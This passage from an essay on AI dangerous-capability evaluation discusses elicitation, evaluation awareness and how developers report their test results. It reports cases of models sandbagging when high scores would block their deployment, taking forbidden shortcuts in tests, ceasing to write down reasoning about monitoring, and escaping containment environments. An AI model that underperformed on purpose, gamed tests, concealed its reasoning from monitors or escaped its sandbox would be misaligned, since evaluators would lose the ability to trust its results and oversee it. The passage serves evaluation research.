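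Elicitation matters again at Critical, the level above High in OpenAI's framework. If Critical began at 80% in this invented example, the model would score below it with the plain prompt and above it with the better scaffold. The plain prompt's 70% is therefore enough to show that the model needs High safeguards, but not that those safeguards are sufficient.

Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro left out further training, which is the most important elicitation condition for a model whose weights anyone can download. Based on Moonshot's comparison with the version that kept the security material, a forecaster should allow for a gain of at least 9.5 points from retraining, and probably more.

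### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this could mislead testers. The model might sandbag (deliberately underperform) on a test of its abilities, or it might act more safely and cooperatively than it would in real use. Most published evidence is about how safely models act, so it is only indirect evidence of how recognising a test affects measured ability.

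Models now recognise tests fairly often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no such awareness to nearly matching American models within a few months.

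It is less clear how recognising an evaluation affects a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been behaving well because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions.

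These results suggest that models often fail such tests because they misjudge what the tester wants, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the Naptime experiments. A tester can therefore try stating the objective plainly before suspecting that a model failed on purpose.

One newer model did seem to react to the mention of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the added sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and this comparison used a single environment, chosen because an earlier model's results there had been the most telling. The sentence also hinted at the test's objective by mentioning behaviour, so the result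 may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. Fable 5.2's ability was the same in both conditions, but the added sentence could have lowered its score on a test that counts shortcuts as successes.

The most relevant evidence on ability itself comes from a March 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in how often a model wrote that it was in an alignment test, but this rise occurred only in alignment tests. In tests of hard engineering tasks, the rate stayed at zero throughout the same training. The model may still have suspected that those tasks were tests, because in both kinds of test it reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it.

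The researchers also ran a question-answering test in which OpenAI's o3 learned that scoring above some threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly. The released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% at the end of an earlier stage of training. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that low scores would block deployment, reasoning about the evaluation no longer increased over that earlier stage. Recognising a test thus seems to matter most when the model also sees a reason to fail. Real dangerous-capability evaluations may give a model such a reason, since a high score can restrict its release and it may have read about such policies in training.

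Sandbagging in 10.8% of runs would lower an average score only modestly, from 80% to about 71% for a model that solves 80% of tasks when it tries. If the model decided independently each time, the chance of it holding back on all five attempts at a task would be less than one in 50,000, so its best result from several attempts would hardly change. Repeated attempts don't help if a model holds back on the same task every time, as Taylor and colleagues' models Cedar and Oak did. In that case, training on the task is the better remedy.

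Testers may also lose the ability to see this reasoning. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, written reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time of release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access (access to a model's internal workings).

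OpenAI's statement *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, which is whether test results hold outside the test. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing. These methods are better for measuring propensities than capabilities. Monitoring can show how a model behaves on the work people give it, but it will not show whether the model can write a working exploit if no employee asks for one.

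Recognizing a test can therefore change a model's score without changing its ability, though no study discussed here measures how often this happens in dangerous-capability tests. To measure it, a tester could give a model two versions of the same hacking task, one in an obvious test environment and one that looks like ordinary work. If the two versions were equally hard, a consistent difference in scores would show how much the setting matters.

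### Criticism and the developers' case

Stein-Perlman's 2025 review of company reports argued that the reports mostly fail to explain why their results imply safety. A report may list strong scores on biology or hacking tests and then conclude that the model is not dangerous, without stating what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. Weak elicitation makes this worse, because the true scores may be higher still. AISI's report on Mythos Preview does well by this standard, since it claims only what the model's successes prove. But AISI was not trying to show that the model was safe, which would be much harder.

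Small differences in wording can matter a great deal to readers who have only the report. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic made the correction openly, and it concerned safeguards rather than the model's abilities. A reader who took the original wording at face value would have had more confidence in the monitoring than the tests justified.

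Testing also often comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outside evaluators have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then, employees may have been using earlier versions for months. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has begun to take on this role and so stands to benefit from the proposal, but its point about timing holds regardless.

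Using a model internally can reveal problems that a company's tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures. The failures were unwanted actions rather than hidden abilities, but tests written before anyone has used a model can miss both.

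Developers can reply that full elicitation is expensive. Skilled work, such as reading failed attempts, building tools and writing demonstrations for fine-tuning, costs more than tokens. Even with AISI's largest budget for hacking challenges, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Worst-case training of the kind OpenAI did for gpt-oss can require millions of dollars of computing, and laboratory trials need participants, supervision and time. More realistic tests can also be risky. In 2026, models escaped from some of the environments developers had built to contain them.

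They can also argue that a clear result needs less elicitation. This is right for a model that already exceeds the threshold, as with the invented 70% score. But GPT-4 Turbo's failure on the buffer-overflow tests also looked clear until Naptime gave it proper tools. A very low score justifies stopping early only if the model had the obvious tools, enough tokens and no reason to refuse, and the testers have confirmed this by reading the failed attempts.

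A developer can reasonably limit elicitation because of its cost and still report what it did. It already knows which version of the model it tested, how many attempts and tokens it allowed, and whether it fine-tuned the model. Yet most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget. A developer could publish these details with little extra work, along with the score that would have changed its decision, and leave out only what would help an attacker.
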